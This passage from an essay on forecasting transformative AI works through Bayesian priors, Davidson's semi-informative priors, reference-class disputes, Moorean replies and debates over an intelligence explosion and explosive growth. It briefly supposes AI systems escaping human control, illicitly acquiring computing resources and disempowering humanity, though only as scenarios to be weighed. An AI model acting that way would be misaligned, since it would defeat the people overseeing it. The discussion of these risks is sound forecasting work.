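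The two claims still constrain each other. The probability that this is the most important century must be at least the probability of transformative AI multiplied by the chance that such AI would make it the most important. If this century has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the most important, and transformative AI would have an even chance of making it so, then the probability of transformative AI is at most 1 in 500. If transformative AI would have only a 1 in 50 chance of making it so, the limit rises to 1 in 20. People who believe in transformative AI and think it would decide the whole future therefore need much stronger evidence than those who expect only another industrial revolution.

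Karnofsky gives separate probabilities for these steps. He put the chance of transformative AI this century at about two thirds, and gave at least an even chance that humans would then soon stop being the main force in events. If they did, he gave at least an even chance that whatever took over could create a stable civilisation lasting billions of years. Multiplying these gives about 33% for the first two steps and 17% for all three, close to the range he claims for the century. A sceptic who finds 17% far too high may doubt only the last step and accept the forecast about AI.

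### Laplace's sunrise

A prior for AI needs a reference class more closely related to AI. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) constructed a prior for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human for no more money. He imagined a person who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop, which is usually considered the start of AI research. Each year, this person learns only how much effort has gone into AI and that nobody has built AGI yet. Davidson asked how likely AGI by 2036 should seem to this person in 2021.

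Davidson began with a problem that Laplace posed. If all you know is that the sun has risen on each of the past *N* days, how confident should you be that it will rise tomorrow? Laplace assumed that the sun rises with the same unknown probability every day, and that before the first day every value of that probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely. His answer, the rule of succession, is (*N* + 1)/(*N* + 2). This is the fraction of days with a sunrise if you add two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without. After three sunrises, the probability of another is 4/5.

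For AI, each year without AGI takes the place of a sunrise. After 64 such years, the chance of another is 65/66. The chance that all 16 years up to 2036 will pass without AGI is

65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81,

or about 80%, which leaves 20% for AGI by 2036.

Davidson rejects this result because the same rule, applied in 1956, would have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year of research and a 91% chance within ten years. Anyone who knows how seldom ambitious projects succeed right away would have found that ridiculous. The answer also depends on the unit of time. The chance of AGI in the first ten years becomes 99% if each trial lasts a month, and 83% if each lasts two years.

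### The chance of success in the first year

Davidson kept Laplace's method of learning from failure but replaced the 50% with a *first-trial probability*, the chance of success on the first attempt. If this is 1/*N*, then after *n* failures the chance of success on the next attempt is

1 / (*N* + *n*/*v*).

The number *v* measures how firmly one holds the original estimate. The smaller *v* is, the faster failures lower the estimate. Davidson prefers values between 0.5 and 1. With *v* = 1 and a first-trial probability of 1/*N*, there is an even chance of success within the first *N* − 1 attempts. A first-trial probability of 1/300 therefore amounts to expecting the work to take about 300 years, with wide uncertainty.

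With that value, the 64 years of failure up to 2020 lower the chance of success in the next year from 1/300 to 1/364. The chance of failing in every year from then through 2036 is 363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379, or 363/379. The probability of AGI by 2036 is therefore 16/379, or 4.2%.

For someone who expected AGI to take three hundred years, 64 years of failure should lower the estimated yearly chance of success by less than a fifth. So the failures only weakly support the argument people sometimes make, that the next decade will probably be no different because AI researchers have tried for decades without success. Davidson concludes that anyone who in 2021 put the probability of AGI by 2036 much below 5% must have relied mainly on a belief that AGI was always going to take hundreds or thousands of years.

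Most of the work therefore lies in choosing the first-trial probability, and Davidson used four reference classes for it.

| Reference class | First-trial probability it suggests | Resulting chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | above 1/3,000; cautiously 1/300; optimistically 1/50 | above 0.5%; 4%; 12% |
| Other transformative technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020 | below 1/100, or more strictly below 1/300 | below 9%, or below 4% |
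| Inventions that transformed work and society | below 1/130 | below 8% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 | about 6% |

Davidson finds the comparison with ambitious technologies the most informative. He lists 11 successes of science and engineering, which took a median of 75 years, and adjusts somewhat for having picked successes. The comparison with other technologies of 2020 is a check on the method. If scientists are working on ten transformative technologies and the method implies that several will arrive in the next decade, its probabilities are too high. The comparison with conjectures has the best data of the four, but solving a conjecture may have little in common with building AGI. Davidson calls all these arguments fairly weak and says that a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more.

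### When the trying began, and what counts as a try

Davidson estimates a 4.2% chance of AGI by 2036 if attempts to build it began in 1956. People could be said to have been trying to automate their work since 5000 BC, and starting then lowers the estimate only to 3.1% if each year is weighted by the technological progress made in it. With that weighting, all the time from 5000 BC to 1956 counts for only 139 modern years. Counting every year equally would lower the chance to about 0.2%, whatever first-trial probability one favours, but it would treat a year of Bronze Age farming as an attempt at AGI on the same scale as a year of modern computer science. Starting in 2000, around the time when computing power comparable to the brain's became affordable, raises the estimate to 4.8%.

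What counts as an attempt matters more. Davidson also tried counting each 1% increase in total research effort, or in the computation used to develop the largest AI systems, as an attempt. Both were growing quickly, so he expected an unusually large number of these attempts before 2036. With his central assumptions, counting years gives a probability of 4%, counting research effort gives 8%, and counting computation gives 15%.

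He then combined these versions, giving each a weight of 30% at the start and keeping 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible. The weights shift slightly because some versions make the failures so far less surprising than others do. These were his results in 2021:

| AGI by | Low estimate | Central estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| 2060 | 3% | 13% | 25% |
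| 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

In the same year, Karnofsky put the probability of transformative AI, a closely related milestone, at over 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. He needed Bayes factors of about 1.3, 7 and 8, respectively, to reach these forecasts from Davidson's central estimates. He needed factors of 180 to 430 for the claim about the most important century.

An obvious objection to the model is that it treats research like repeated draws from an urn, when later attempts build on earlier ones. Davidson also tried models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. These give AGI a much lower chance in the early years, but after a few decades their estimates are within a factor of two of the simple model's, because nobody knows how many steps remain. He admits he tested only a few such models. A more serious limitation is that he deliberately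 left out all evidence about how close AI systems are to AGI and how fast they are improving.

### What later evidence does to the 2021 numbers

Because of this omission, it is a mistake to quote 8% as today's probability of AGI by 2036. With a first-trial probability of 1/300 and calendar years as trials, six more years without AGI reduce the model's probability of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 10/379, or 2.6%. The person in isolation, who knows only that AGI has not been built, would have become more doubtful, which is odd because AI became able to write software and help with AI research in those same years.

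Everyone else has to multiply their prior odds by a Bayes factor for what has happened since 2020. One example is METR's estimate that Anthropic now makes progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. Suppose, for illustration, that such a speed-up by 2026 had a 60% chance if AGI will arrive by 2036 and a 5% chance if it won't. The Bayes factor is then 12, which raises a prior of 8% to 51%. A sceptic with the same prior who thinks AI could easily have sped up programming and then stalled might replace the 5% with 20%, which gives a factor of 3 and a posterior of 21%.

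The computation-based prior already accounts for rapid growth in computing power, so the only evidence a person who uses it may add is what AI systems turned out to be able to do with that power.

MacAskill's own view has changed a lot. In 2025 he told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he took seriously the idea of human-level AI within three to five years. He contrasted the outside view, which relies on reference classes and broad trends, with the inside view, which relies on understanding how the thing being forecast works. By his informal count, people he knows who took the inside view had done better on the coronavirus, vaccines, solar power and AI. He wished he had kept a proper score, and without one it is hard to tell how many failed predictions he has forgotten. He also acknowledged that superforecasters, people with top records in forecasting tournaments, do not share many of his current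 views.

### Reference class tennis

Any event belongs to many classes, which usually have different frequencies. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and the rules of probability do not solve it. In disputes about AI, it often leads to "reference class tennis". A sceptic compares forecasts of transformative AI with religious prophecies that the world would soon end, or with earlier hype about AI, and a believer responds by comparing transformative AI with farming and the Industrial Revolution. They can continue like this for as long as both can think of new classes.

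A reference class is more useful if it has a record we can count, and if what its members have in common affects how likely the event is. Prophecies of the end of the world do well on the first criterion but poorly on the second, at least when they are used to judge a forecast based on measurements. They are still some evidence of how readily people believe that their own generation will see the great change.

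It also matters how someone found the reference class. A sweeping forecast has many implications, and a critic who searches them all will probably find one that sounds extremely unlikely. In principle, one such implication is enough to make the forecast unlikely, because a claim cannot be more probable than anything it implies. But the critic still has to justify the low prior for that implication, and the argument about early centuries shows that such a prior can easily be off by a factor of a hundred. Believers can likewise search for a comparison that makes the forecast look likely. Using several classes and stating the weight given to each, as Davidson did, at least lets readers change the weights.

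### Is there a right answer?

The 2026 essay *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* argues that no single best number exists for the chance of an AI catastrophe, because reasonable scientific frameworks can arrive at substantially different values from the available evidence. It calls such probabilities non-canonical. The chance that a large asteroid will wipe us out, by contrast, is canonical, because astronomers agree on how orbits work and their observations keep narrowing the estimate.

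One reason is that a theory that predicts an AI disaster and a theory that predicts a good outcome may fit the years before the disaster equally well. Another safe year then has a Bayes factor close to 1, so people keep their priors. The same event may even move their estimates further apart. If a new AI system finds many unknown security flaws, one person may conclude that AI is escaping our control, while another expects the scare to lead to regulation that makes disaster less likely. The author adds that no finite stretch of history can confirm a "permanent loss of humanity's potential", a common definition of existential catastrophe, because humanity might still recover later.

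A natural reply is that people can calculate the odds of things that have never happened. Astronomers on a planet that had never been hit could still work out what a moon-sized object heading towards them would do. The essay accepts this but argues that people who disagree about AI disagree about the mechanism itself, while those astronomers agree on the physics.

That is true, but people can examine parts of the mechanism now. Theories of AI catastrophe include beliefs about how training shapes AI systems, how companies behave under competition and how quickly governments react. The essay assumes, without proving it, that two such theories would always fit the evidence equally well, which would be a remarkable coincidence. If one theory made each year's events only 20% more probable than its rival did, ten years of events would give a Bayes factor of about six in its favor.

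The argument is also weaker against forecasts that AI will soon do research than against forecasts of catastrophe, because people who disagree about whether AI will soon do research should expect different things from next year's AI systems. The essay's own remedy is for opponents to agree in advance on an early sign of disaster, such as an AI system illicitly acquiring computing resources worth $100 million, and on how that sign should change their views.

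*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) raises the problem of disasters that nobody has thought of yet. It argues that probabilities lose much of their meaning when we can't list the possible outcomes. It proposes that one team write detailed scenarios of AI disasters while insurance underwriters, working independently, estimate how likely and how costly each would be. The proposal is modelled on an exercise in which the US government asks insurers what they would lose if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta. That exercise makes an unprecedented event concrete, but it covers only the losses. The underwriters would have to estimate the probability of an AI disaster themselves, and for that they would need a reference class.

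### Working with a range of priors

People who cannot agree on a prior can still list several and work out how strong the evidence would need to be for each. The table does this for AGI by 2036, using Davidson's low, central and high estimates from 2021 and a much more sceptical prior of 1 in 1,000. The Bayes factors cover everything learned since 2020.

| Prior | Bayes factor needed to reach 50% | Bayes factor needed to reach 90% | Posterior if the factor is 20 |
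|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 999 | 8,991 | 2% |
| 1% | 99 | 891 | 17% |
| 8% | 11.5 | 104 | 63% |
| 18% | 4.6 | 41 | 81% |

Even people who agree that the evidence multiplies the odds by 20 can end up anywhere between 2% and 81%, so a forecaster who reports only the final number hides most of the disagreement. But some priors in the table are harder to defend than others. In Davidson's model with calendar years, a prior of 0.1% requires a first-trial probability of about 1 in 16,000. Anyone who holds that prior must also think that, as of 1956, AGI would probably take more than 15,000 years of research. There may be a good argument for that, but it would need more than the claim that most centuries are not special.

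## What would have to be revised if the forecast were true?

We can ask what else we would have to stop believing if we accepted a strange claim, as well as comparing it with past cases. If a neighbour says she has bought a horse, we can believe her and change almost none of our other beliefs. If she adds that the horse can fly, we would have to give up most of what we know about horses and some of what we know about flight.

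If a forecast contradicts a belief, they can't both be true, so someone who is 99.9% sure of the belief can give the forecast a probability of at most 0.1%. It is harder to find a belief that really contradicts the forecast and to decide how sure of it we should be.

### The web of belief

In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), the American philosopher W. V. Quine compared our beliefs to a fabric that touches experience only at its edges, and he later wrote of a "web of belief". Beliefs about what is in front of us lie near the edge, while logic and mathematics lie near the centre. When experience contradicts what we expected, we have to change some belief, but we can usually choose which. A woman who sees a stone hanging in mid-air could give up the law of gravity, look for a wire or decide that she is dreaming. Quine held that we could in principle revise any belief, even a law of logic,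 and that we can keep any belief if we change enough of the others.

He thought we choose partly by disturbing the web as little as possible, which is why most people would look for the wire. But he also valued simplicity, and physicists have accepted very large revisions when the resulting theory was simpler and explained more. So the need for a large revision counts against a claim but doesn't rule it out.

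We can also easily misjudge the size of a revision. Rinard's *Why Philosophy Can Overturn Common Sense* criticises a rule proposed by the philosopher Gilbert Harman, which tells us to make the smallest change that leaves our beliefs simple and coherent. Rinard objects that the rule favours keeping a belief because we would lose other beliefs that depend on it, when their dependence is no reason to keep it. Suppose a man expects the next forty years to be much like the last forty, and his beliefs about his pension, the value of his house and his children's careers all depend on this expectation. Giving it up would force him to rethink his whole life, but that is no evidence that it is true. A belief's independent support is what matters, and a belief on which many others depend may have very little.

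### The Moorean argument

The English philosopher G. E. Moore answered sceptics about the external world by holding up his hands. He was surer that he had hands than he could ever be of a sceptic's premises. A Moorean argument, in general, rejects an argument because its conclusion is less believable than the denial of one of its premises. Kelly (2008), in *Common Sense as Evidence*, defends this kind of reply to metaphysicians who hold that tables do not exist. In premise form it runs roughly:

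1. If your theory is true, there are no wooden tables.
2. There are wooden tables.
3. Therefore your theory is false.

Many people reject forecasts of transformative AI in the same way, without finding a mistake in them:

1. If this argument is sound, the world economy will one day grow by 30% a year.
2. The world economy will never grow by 30% a year.
3. Therefore this argument is not sound.

Kelly defends such a reply against the charge of dogmatism by arguing that a reasonable person uses all the evidence, including what they already know. A detective who ignored some of what he knew about a murder because he was not completely certain of it might well accuse the wrong person. But Kelly's defense applies only to knowledge. Someone who rejects a theory because it conflicts with a prejudice is dogmatic, even if the prejudice feels exactly like knowledge.

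Kelly gives an example of evidence that one may rightly dismiss. His family regularly receives letters for a Frederick Jacobs, whom none of them has met. The letters are some evidence that Jacobs lives there, and a stranger who looked in the letterbox should take them seriously. Kelly can dismiss them because he knows who lives in his house.

Nobody knows the economy of 2060 the way Kelly knows his house. We can see that the second premise about tables is true, but the second premise about growth is itself a sweeping forecast. The Moorean reply works well against a forecast for next month, or against a theory that implies the economy is already growing by 30%. It gets weaker the further ahead the forecast is, because we are less able to claim we know that things will continue as usual.

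Knowledge can also be lost. In another of Kelly's examples, someone tosses a coin so many times that he knows it is fair, and then it lands heads again and again. He can't reasonably dismiss the new tosses as misleading on the grounds that he knows the coin is fair. After enough of them, he no longer knows it. Similarly, a person who was entitled in 2015 to dismiss the idea of machines doing research cannot assume he will always be entitled to dismiss it.

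People tend to overlook that the Moorean reply also requires doubting the premises of the argument it rejects. Suppose that a valid argument for explosive growth has three premises and that a sceptic gives its conclusion a probability of 1%. The probabilities the sceptic gives to each premise being false must then add up to at least 99%, so at least one premise can have a probability of no more than 67%. The sceptic does not have to know which premise is false, but cannot consistently find all three very likely.

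### How common sense loses

Kelly thinks that science can overturn common sense much more easily than philosophy can, because a scientific theory can make surprising predictions that come true. Someone who gives a theory almost no chance may still agree that a certain observation would make it very likely. If that observation then occurs, they have to change their mind by their own standards. Metaphysicians can't support their theories this way. Kelly notes, for example, that a shortage of places to sit would not confirm the theory that there are no chairs.

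Forecasts of AI are like science in that even a very sceptical person can say now which developments in the next few years would change their mind.

Rinard replies that observations never overturn common sense by themselves. Her main example is Einstein's special theory of relativity. According to common sense, two events either happen at the same time or don't. In Einstein's theory, the answer depends on the frame of reference, and no frame is the right one. A rival theory, the neo-Lorentzian view, fits every possible observation equally well but keeps the common-sense belief by adding that one frame is the right one. Physicists prefer Einstein's theory because it is simpler. They therefore rely on a philosophical principle, that we should prefer simpler theories, to reject a belief that almost everybody held. If one such principle can justify rejecting common sense, Rinard argues, we cannot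 dismiss other philosophical arguments against common sense without examining their premises.

This is a good reason to examine the premises of an argument about AI, but it does not show that they are strong. Simplicity also helps less here than in physics. Income per person in the richest countries has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, and a straight line through that record is simple. World output has grown faster and faster over 10,000 years, and a single curve through that record is also simple. Anyone who wants the simplest forecast must first choose which record to extend. These two forecasts, unlike the two theories of relativity, will eventually lead to different observations.

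### When every theory is bizarre

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel goes further in *The Crazyist Metaphysics of Mind* (2014). He argues that every well-developed theory of how minds fit into the world is bizarre, meaning contrary to common sense. People who believe in immaterial souls have to decide whether frogs have them and, if not, which animals do. People who think only matter exists have trouble explaining why a brain is conscious but a country, which also processes information and responds to its surroundings, is not. Schwitzgebel suspects that our common-sense ideas about such matters contradict one another, so no coherent theory could respect them all. If so, something bizarre must be true, and a theory's bizarreness is no reason to reject it in favor of another.

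This partly applies to the coming decades, which helps the case for transformative AI. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, the full report behind his estimates for explosive growth, Davidson (2021) looked for a theory that explains why growth in rich countries has been so steady, and found this surprisingly hard. In most of the theories, growth is steady only if some quantity has exactly the right value. With the slightest deviation, growth either shrinks to zero or goes to infinity. One recent theory avoids this problem, but it implies that the number of firms grows faster than the population, and that output would become infinite if governments banned new firms.

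But Davidson also found an explanation that is not bizarre, and he gave it a probability of about 75%. Ideas get harder to find, but incomes have kept growing because a growing population has supplied more researchers. As population growth slows, economic growth should gradually slow too. A sceptic about explosive growth can therefore hold a sober and coherent view of this century. Schwitzgebel thinks nobody can hold such a view of the mind. The same growth theory, however, implies explosive growth if machines can replace the researchers.

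### A scale of revisions

These arguments suggest that we should sort forecasts by how well we have tested the beliefs they contradict, not by how strange they feel or how many other beliefs they would make us revise.

| What the forecast contradicts | Example | Weight against the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| A law of physics | Energy never comes from nothing | Nearly decisive |
| A regularity that has held under many different conditions, including conditions like those in the forecast | In a mature field, new discoveries take more and more research | Heavy, unless the forecaster can explain why this case differs |
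| A regularity with known exceptions | World growth stays within the range seen so far | Moderate; the exceptions show roughly how often it fails |
| A habit of expectation, which nobody has tested under the forecast's conditions | Only people can do original research | Slight |

The forecast that AI will replace the best human researchers in 2027 mostly contradicts the habit of assuming that research needs people. People have always done it, but until recently nothing else could have. The forecast doesn't contradict any law of physics, since human brains do research with very little energy. The date is harder to accept, because ambitious projects usually take longer than their supporters expect. That pattern has exceptions, so it is moderate evidence against 2027 and much weaker evidence against 2040.

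Explosive growth would break a pattern of steady economic growth that has been broken before. In the data Davidson used, the world economy first grew by more than 0.03% a year around 5000 BC, by more than 0.3% around 1400 and by more than 3% shortly after 1900. Each of those rates was far above anything people had experienced before. But growth in the richest economies has not accelerated for over a century, and even China, which could copy technology from richer countries, averaged only 9.5% a year between 1979 and 2018.

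Physics limits how long explosive growth could last but does not prevent it from starting. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates that humanity could use about a hundred times as much built-up land as it does now, and perhaps a thousand times as much energy, without leaving the Earth. If output needed land and energy in fixed proportion, it could grow a hundredfold before the land ran out, which would take about 18 years at 30% growth a year.

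The forecast that human control will end contradicts some of the least tested beliefs, because nobody has ever seen institutions that could do without people. It still feels like the strangest of the three forecasts. Believers also have to accept that people would fail to notice the danger or fail to stop it. People often correct their institutions, but there are many historical cases in which they didn't.

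A forecast can require little revision of what we know and still be unlikely. The forecast that a stranger called Agnes will telephone you at 3.07 tomorrow afternoon contradicts nothing you know, but it is almost certainly false. The forecast that AI will disempower humanity also has no track record to support it, so the case for it depends on the theory behind it.

### The case against an intelligence explosion

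The idea of an intelligence explosion, which the mathematician I. J. Good proposed in the 1960s, shows how much can depend on identifying the right belief to revise. Good argued that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It could therefore design a better machine, which could design one better still.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) argues against a strong version of this idea, in which the general intelligence of self-improving machines grows at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human, and humanity's fate depends on them. Many supporters expect hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises as intelligence increases, so that intelligence becomes infinite at a finite date. In one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence grows a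 thousandfold in just under 18 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

Thorstad gives five reasons for doubt, starting with the slogan that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Unlike Sagan, he defines his terms. An extraordinary claim is an implausible one, meaning it has a low prior probability, and it needs strong evidence to become credible. Defined this way, the slogan follows from Bayes' theorem, but we can't use it to determine whether the prior is low. He has to show that it is low with his other four reasons, and the first adds nothing to them.

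Thorstad's next reason is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced more than forty new drugs approved in the United States, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, yet the growth of crop yields fell by 15%. The capacity of computer chips kept doubling about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but research productivity fell eighteen-fold, so the industry needed vastly more labour and capital to keep up the pace. Thorstad adds that machines would face the same difficulty, because the easy ideas are running out regardless of who does the research.

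He also expects bottlenecks. If engineers speed up nine tenths of a process without limit but cannot speed up the last tenth, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. There are also physical constraints. The smallest transistors are only about ten atoms across, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars.

His last reason is that intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than computing power. Exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, weather prediction and protein folding. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, a factor of about 33 million, but few people would call today's computers 33 million times as intelligent as those of 1972.

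This last argument depends heavily on the choice of scale. A chess player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten times as much as that opponent, and one rated 800 points above should score about a hundred times as much. So when a player's rating rises linearly, the odds of beating a given opponent rise exponentially. Thorstad is right, though, that people who talk of machines a thousand times as intelligent as us should explain what quantity they are multiplying.

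Thorstad is most convincing against particular arguments for an intelligence explosion. The philosopher David Chalmers supports the idea that more intelligent designers build proportionally more intelligent systems by contrasting Alan Turing, who helped to invent the computer, with an average person, who would have designed nothing of importance. Thorstad answers that one example from the earliest days of computing, when good ideas were easier to find, cannot show what happens after many rounds of improvement. Bostrom's model assumes that improvement gets easier as machines get more intelligent. He supports this with the steady doubling of chip capacity, but he treats research effort as constant when it had risen about eighteen-fold.

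### Growth despite diminishing returns

Such figures do not show that diminishing returns would stop an intelligence explosion, though many people conclude that they do. Chip capacity doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014 while the research needed for each doubling rose eighteen-fold, so each doubling took about 14% more research than the one before. Whether diminishing returns would stop an explosion depends on how fast the supply of research grows.

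Suppose, for illustration, that AI systems do all the research on chips, and that doubling the capacity of chips doubles the amount of research they can do. The next doubling then needs 14% more research, but twice as much is available, so it takes only 57% as long. If the first doubling takes 24 months, the next takes 14 and the one after that takes 8. Now suppose that doubling the capacity of chips adds only 10% to useful research, perhaps because running experiments and building factories take as long as before. Each doubling then takes about 4% longer than the last. Ideas get harder to find at the same rate in both cases, but growth is explosive only in the first.

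A reader makes this point in a discussion of *Summary*, a post about Thorstad's paper on the Effective Altruism Forum: the research done by AI could grow faster than the difficulty of improving AI. Erdil and Besiroglu work it out for the whole economy. In their model, output depends on technology, *A*, and on physical inputs such as machines and AI workers, *K*:

*Y* = *A* × *K*^β

The exponent β measures what more physical inputs achieve. If β is 1, doubling them doubles output. If land or some other resource that we cannot multiply holds production back, β is lower. Technology grows at a rate proportional to

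*A*^(−φ) × *I*^λ

where *I* is the investment in research. A larger φ means that ideas get harder to find more quickly, and a larger λ means that extra research achieves more. When AI can replace workers, people can turn output into more of every input, and growth becomes hyperbolic if

λ/φ + β > 1.

The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, whose work is also Thorstad's source for the eighteen-fold fall, estimate λ/φ at about 0.32 for the American economy, which means strongly diminishing returns. If a country permanently doubles its research effort, its technology grows faster for a while, but growth returns to its old rate once technology has risen by an extra 25% or so. Even so, β only has to exceed 0.68 for growth to accelerate. If β is 1, doubling all the inputs eventually multiplies output by about 2.5, which is more than enough to double the inputs again, but if β is 0.6, output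 is multiplied by only 1.9 and growth slows.

Erdil and Besiroglu think that β is probably well above 0.68, but they admit that present-day estimates may not hold in an economy short of land, energy or something nobody has thought of. They conclude that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI automates nearly all work, and they call any probability below 20% unreasonably low. That threshold seems too strict since, as they acknowledge, they are applying models of human economies to an economy unlike any that economists have studied.

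They also answer the argument about bottlenecks. Thorstad's tenfold limit depends on the last tenth of the work getting no additional resources. If people who used to do the other nine tenths move to it, output could rise a hundredfold under moderate assumptions about how much the tasks depend on one another. Even a tenfold increase over eight years would mean growth of 33% a year. Such a bottleneck could therefore stop intelligence from growing a thousandfold and still allow several years of explosive economic growth.

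Davidson also argues from history that falling birth rates, not diminishing returns, ended the long acceleration of growth. In the models he examined, growth would have kept accelerating through the twentieth century if higher output had still led to more people. If diminishing returns had ended the acceleration, they might also prevent AI from restarting it. Some evidence that more people produce more ideas comes from five regions that had no contact with one another for thousands of years. Their order by technology in 1500 exactly matched their order by population in 10,000 BC, which would happen by chance only once in 120 times. But the region with the most people also had the most plants and animals that were easy to domesticate, so population may not be the whole explanation. The Industrial Revolution also came on faster than one would expect from a smooth feedback loop, which suggests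 that something else changed as well.

### What each side has to give up

Both sides accept that ideas get harder to find, a pattern that has held in medicine, farming and electronics. Chalmers and Bostrom's version of the intelligence explosion requires this pattern to fail, or at least to pause through many rounds of self-improvement. It therefore belongs in the second row of the table, and Thorstad is right to demand very strong evidence for it.

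Davidson, Erdil and Besiroglu can keep the regularity, but they have to give up the belief that investing more money can't produce more workers. That has been true in rich countries since about 1880, but only because the workers were human. Nobody has tested it with machines that can do everything a worker does, so the belief is much closer to a habit. Asked, in effect, whether he was claiming that "this time is different", Davidson answered that AI research would yield far higher returns than research has in the past century, but that it would also bring back the feedback loop that operated before 1880.

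Thorstad can accept much of this, because he treats the economic claims as weaker and worth serious consideration. But if he grants that AI could do research as well as people, he can't rely on diminishing returns alone. He also has to argue that the supply of useful research would grow too slowly to overcome them, or that some bottleneck or physical limit would end the acceleration before machines were orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Growth has often slowed in this way. For example, Thorstad cites a 1960 forecast that the world's population would be infinite by 2026. His doubt is therefore reasonable, but it concerns how long an acceleration would last and gives little reason to think that none will begin.

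The evidence from 2025 and 2026 mostly concerns how an explosion would begin. METR estimated that research at Anthropic had doubled in speed, largely because of AI. This counts against the view that AI could not take over a substantial part of research. It helps much less in deciding between Thorstad and his opponents, because he accepts that research may improve AI somewhat beyond its present level before diminishing returns set in. A single doubling of speed is about what one would expect either early in an explosion or from a useful tool that soon runs into bottlenecks.

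The estimate also does not show that AI can replace workers in the rest of the economy, which explosive growth would require. The economists in Karger and colleagues' survey evidently doubted that it can, since they forecast modest growth even for the rapid scenario. Davidson himself saw no sign of acceleration in the economic statistics of 2021, and took this as a reason to doubt that explosive growth would come within about twenty years.

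Better evidence would come from following several rounds of improvement. If each gain in AI makes the next one arrive sooner, even though the next one takes more research, the supply of research is growing faster than the difficulty of finding improvements. If the gains start to take longer while companies use ever more AI researchers, new ideas are becoming harder to find, as Thorstad argues, faster than the added researchers can make up for.

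## Is the ordinary alternative coherent?

We can't work out a Bayes factor from a claim alone, because it also depends on what we should expect if the claim is false. If ordinary startups tripled their sales as often as future giants do, the founder's record would have given the listener no reason to think the startup more likely to become a giant.

A sceptic has to describe the futures in which transformative AI fails to arrive, because nobody can count them the way we can count the startups that never became giants.

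### The catch-all hypothesis

A claim's bare negation is its *catch-all hypothesis*. It lumps together every alternative, including those nobody has thought of. "AGI will not arrive by 2036" would be true if AI progress stopped next year, if AI became superb at programming but hopeless at running a shop, or if AGI arrived in 2037. Each of these leads us to expect something different from AI in 2026, so the catch-all predicts nothing definite until someone divides it into alternatives and weights them. If H is the claim, E the evidence, and A₁, A₂ and so on the alternatives, then

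P(E|not H) = P(E|A₁) × P(A₁|not H) + P(E|A₂) × P(A₂|not H) + …

Take the speed-up that METR estimated at Anthropic, and suppose again that it had a 60% chance if AGI will arrive by 2036. A sceptic might divide up the other possibilities like this, with invented numbers:

| Why AGI does not arrive by 2036 | Weight | Chance of the speed-up by 2026 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI progress stalls early | 50% | 2% | 1% |
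| AI masters tasks whose results are easy to check, and little else | 20% | 40% | 8% |
| Progress continues, but AGI takes longer | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Something nobody has thought of | 10% | unknown | 0 to 10% |

If AGI will not arrive by 2036, the speed-up then had a 13% to 23% chance of happening, which gives a Bayes factor of 2.6 to 4.6. A sceptic who had considered only an early stall would have calculated a factor of 30 and conceded far too much. Without describing any alternative, a sceptic can also make the opposite mistake of saying after every advance that it was to be expected.

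The evidence also lowers the weight on an early stall from 50% to at most 8%, and raises the weight on the second alternative from 20% to at least 35%. The sceptic can still doubt that AGI will arrive by 2036, but an early stall can no longer be the main reason.

"Things will go on as normal" is just as vague, because it could mean that the economy keeps growing by 2 or 3% a year or that AI keeps improving as fast as it has since 2020. It is not obvious that both trends can continue for long. The economists in Karger and colleagues' survey combined rapid progress in AI with ordinary growth up to 2030, which is a definite view that could turn out to be wrong.

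### Strange futures on every side

Karnofsky, in *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild*, asks what people who reject his forecast expect in the very long run. His own radical view is that there is a good chance that AI will set off an explosion of productivity by 2100, and that people or their digital descendants could start to settle the galaxy soon afterwards. Settling it at the speed of a fast existing spacecraft would take about 1.4 billion years, and he thinks it would really take far less. We would then be living at the start of the relatively short period in which a nearly lifeless galaxy fills up, and would be among the first of an enormous number of people. He admits that this sounds like a delusion of grandeur.

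On what he calls the conservative view, all this will happen much later. It might take 500 years, which is longer than the time since Newton, or civilisations might rise and fall for 100,000 years first, ten times as long as they have existed so far. But on a chart one metre wide that covers 15 billion years, 100,000 years is less than a hundredth of a millimetre. The conservative therefore also believes that we live at the start of the galaxy's settlement.

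The sceptic believes that nobody from Earth will ever settle the galaxy. Karnofsky lists many ways this could be true. Settling other planets may be impossible, or impossible to keep up for billions of years. People may never want to do it, or may stop each other. Humanity may die out without leaving behind intelligent machines that could spread in its place. Aliens may get there first, or may already be everywhere and hiding from us, in which case they are leaving the energy of all the stars we can see untouched. The last possibility on his list is something he hasn't thought of. He gives these possibilities a combined probability of more than 50%, but he thinks it is wild to be nearly certain that we will never settle the galaxy.

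He thinks our situation is strange because space travel seems feasible and yet the galaxy looks empty. A crowded galaxy would have been less strange, as would a world where nobody could hope to build a computer or leave the planet. He prefers the explanation that intelligent life is extremely rare. If astronomers found signs of it elsewhere, he would doubt his view much more, because whatever had stopped the others from spreading would probably stop us too.

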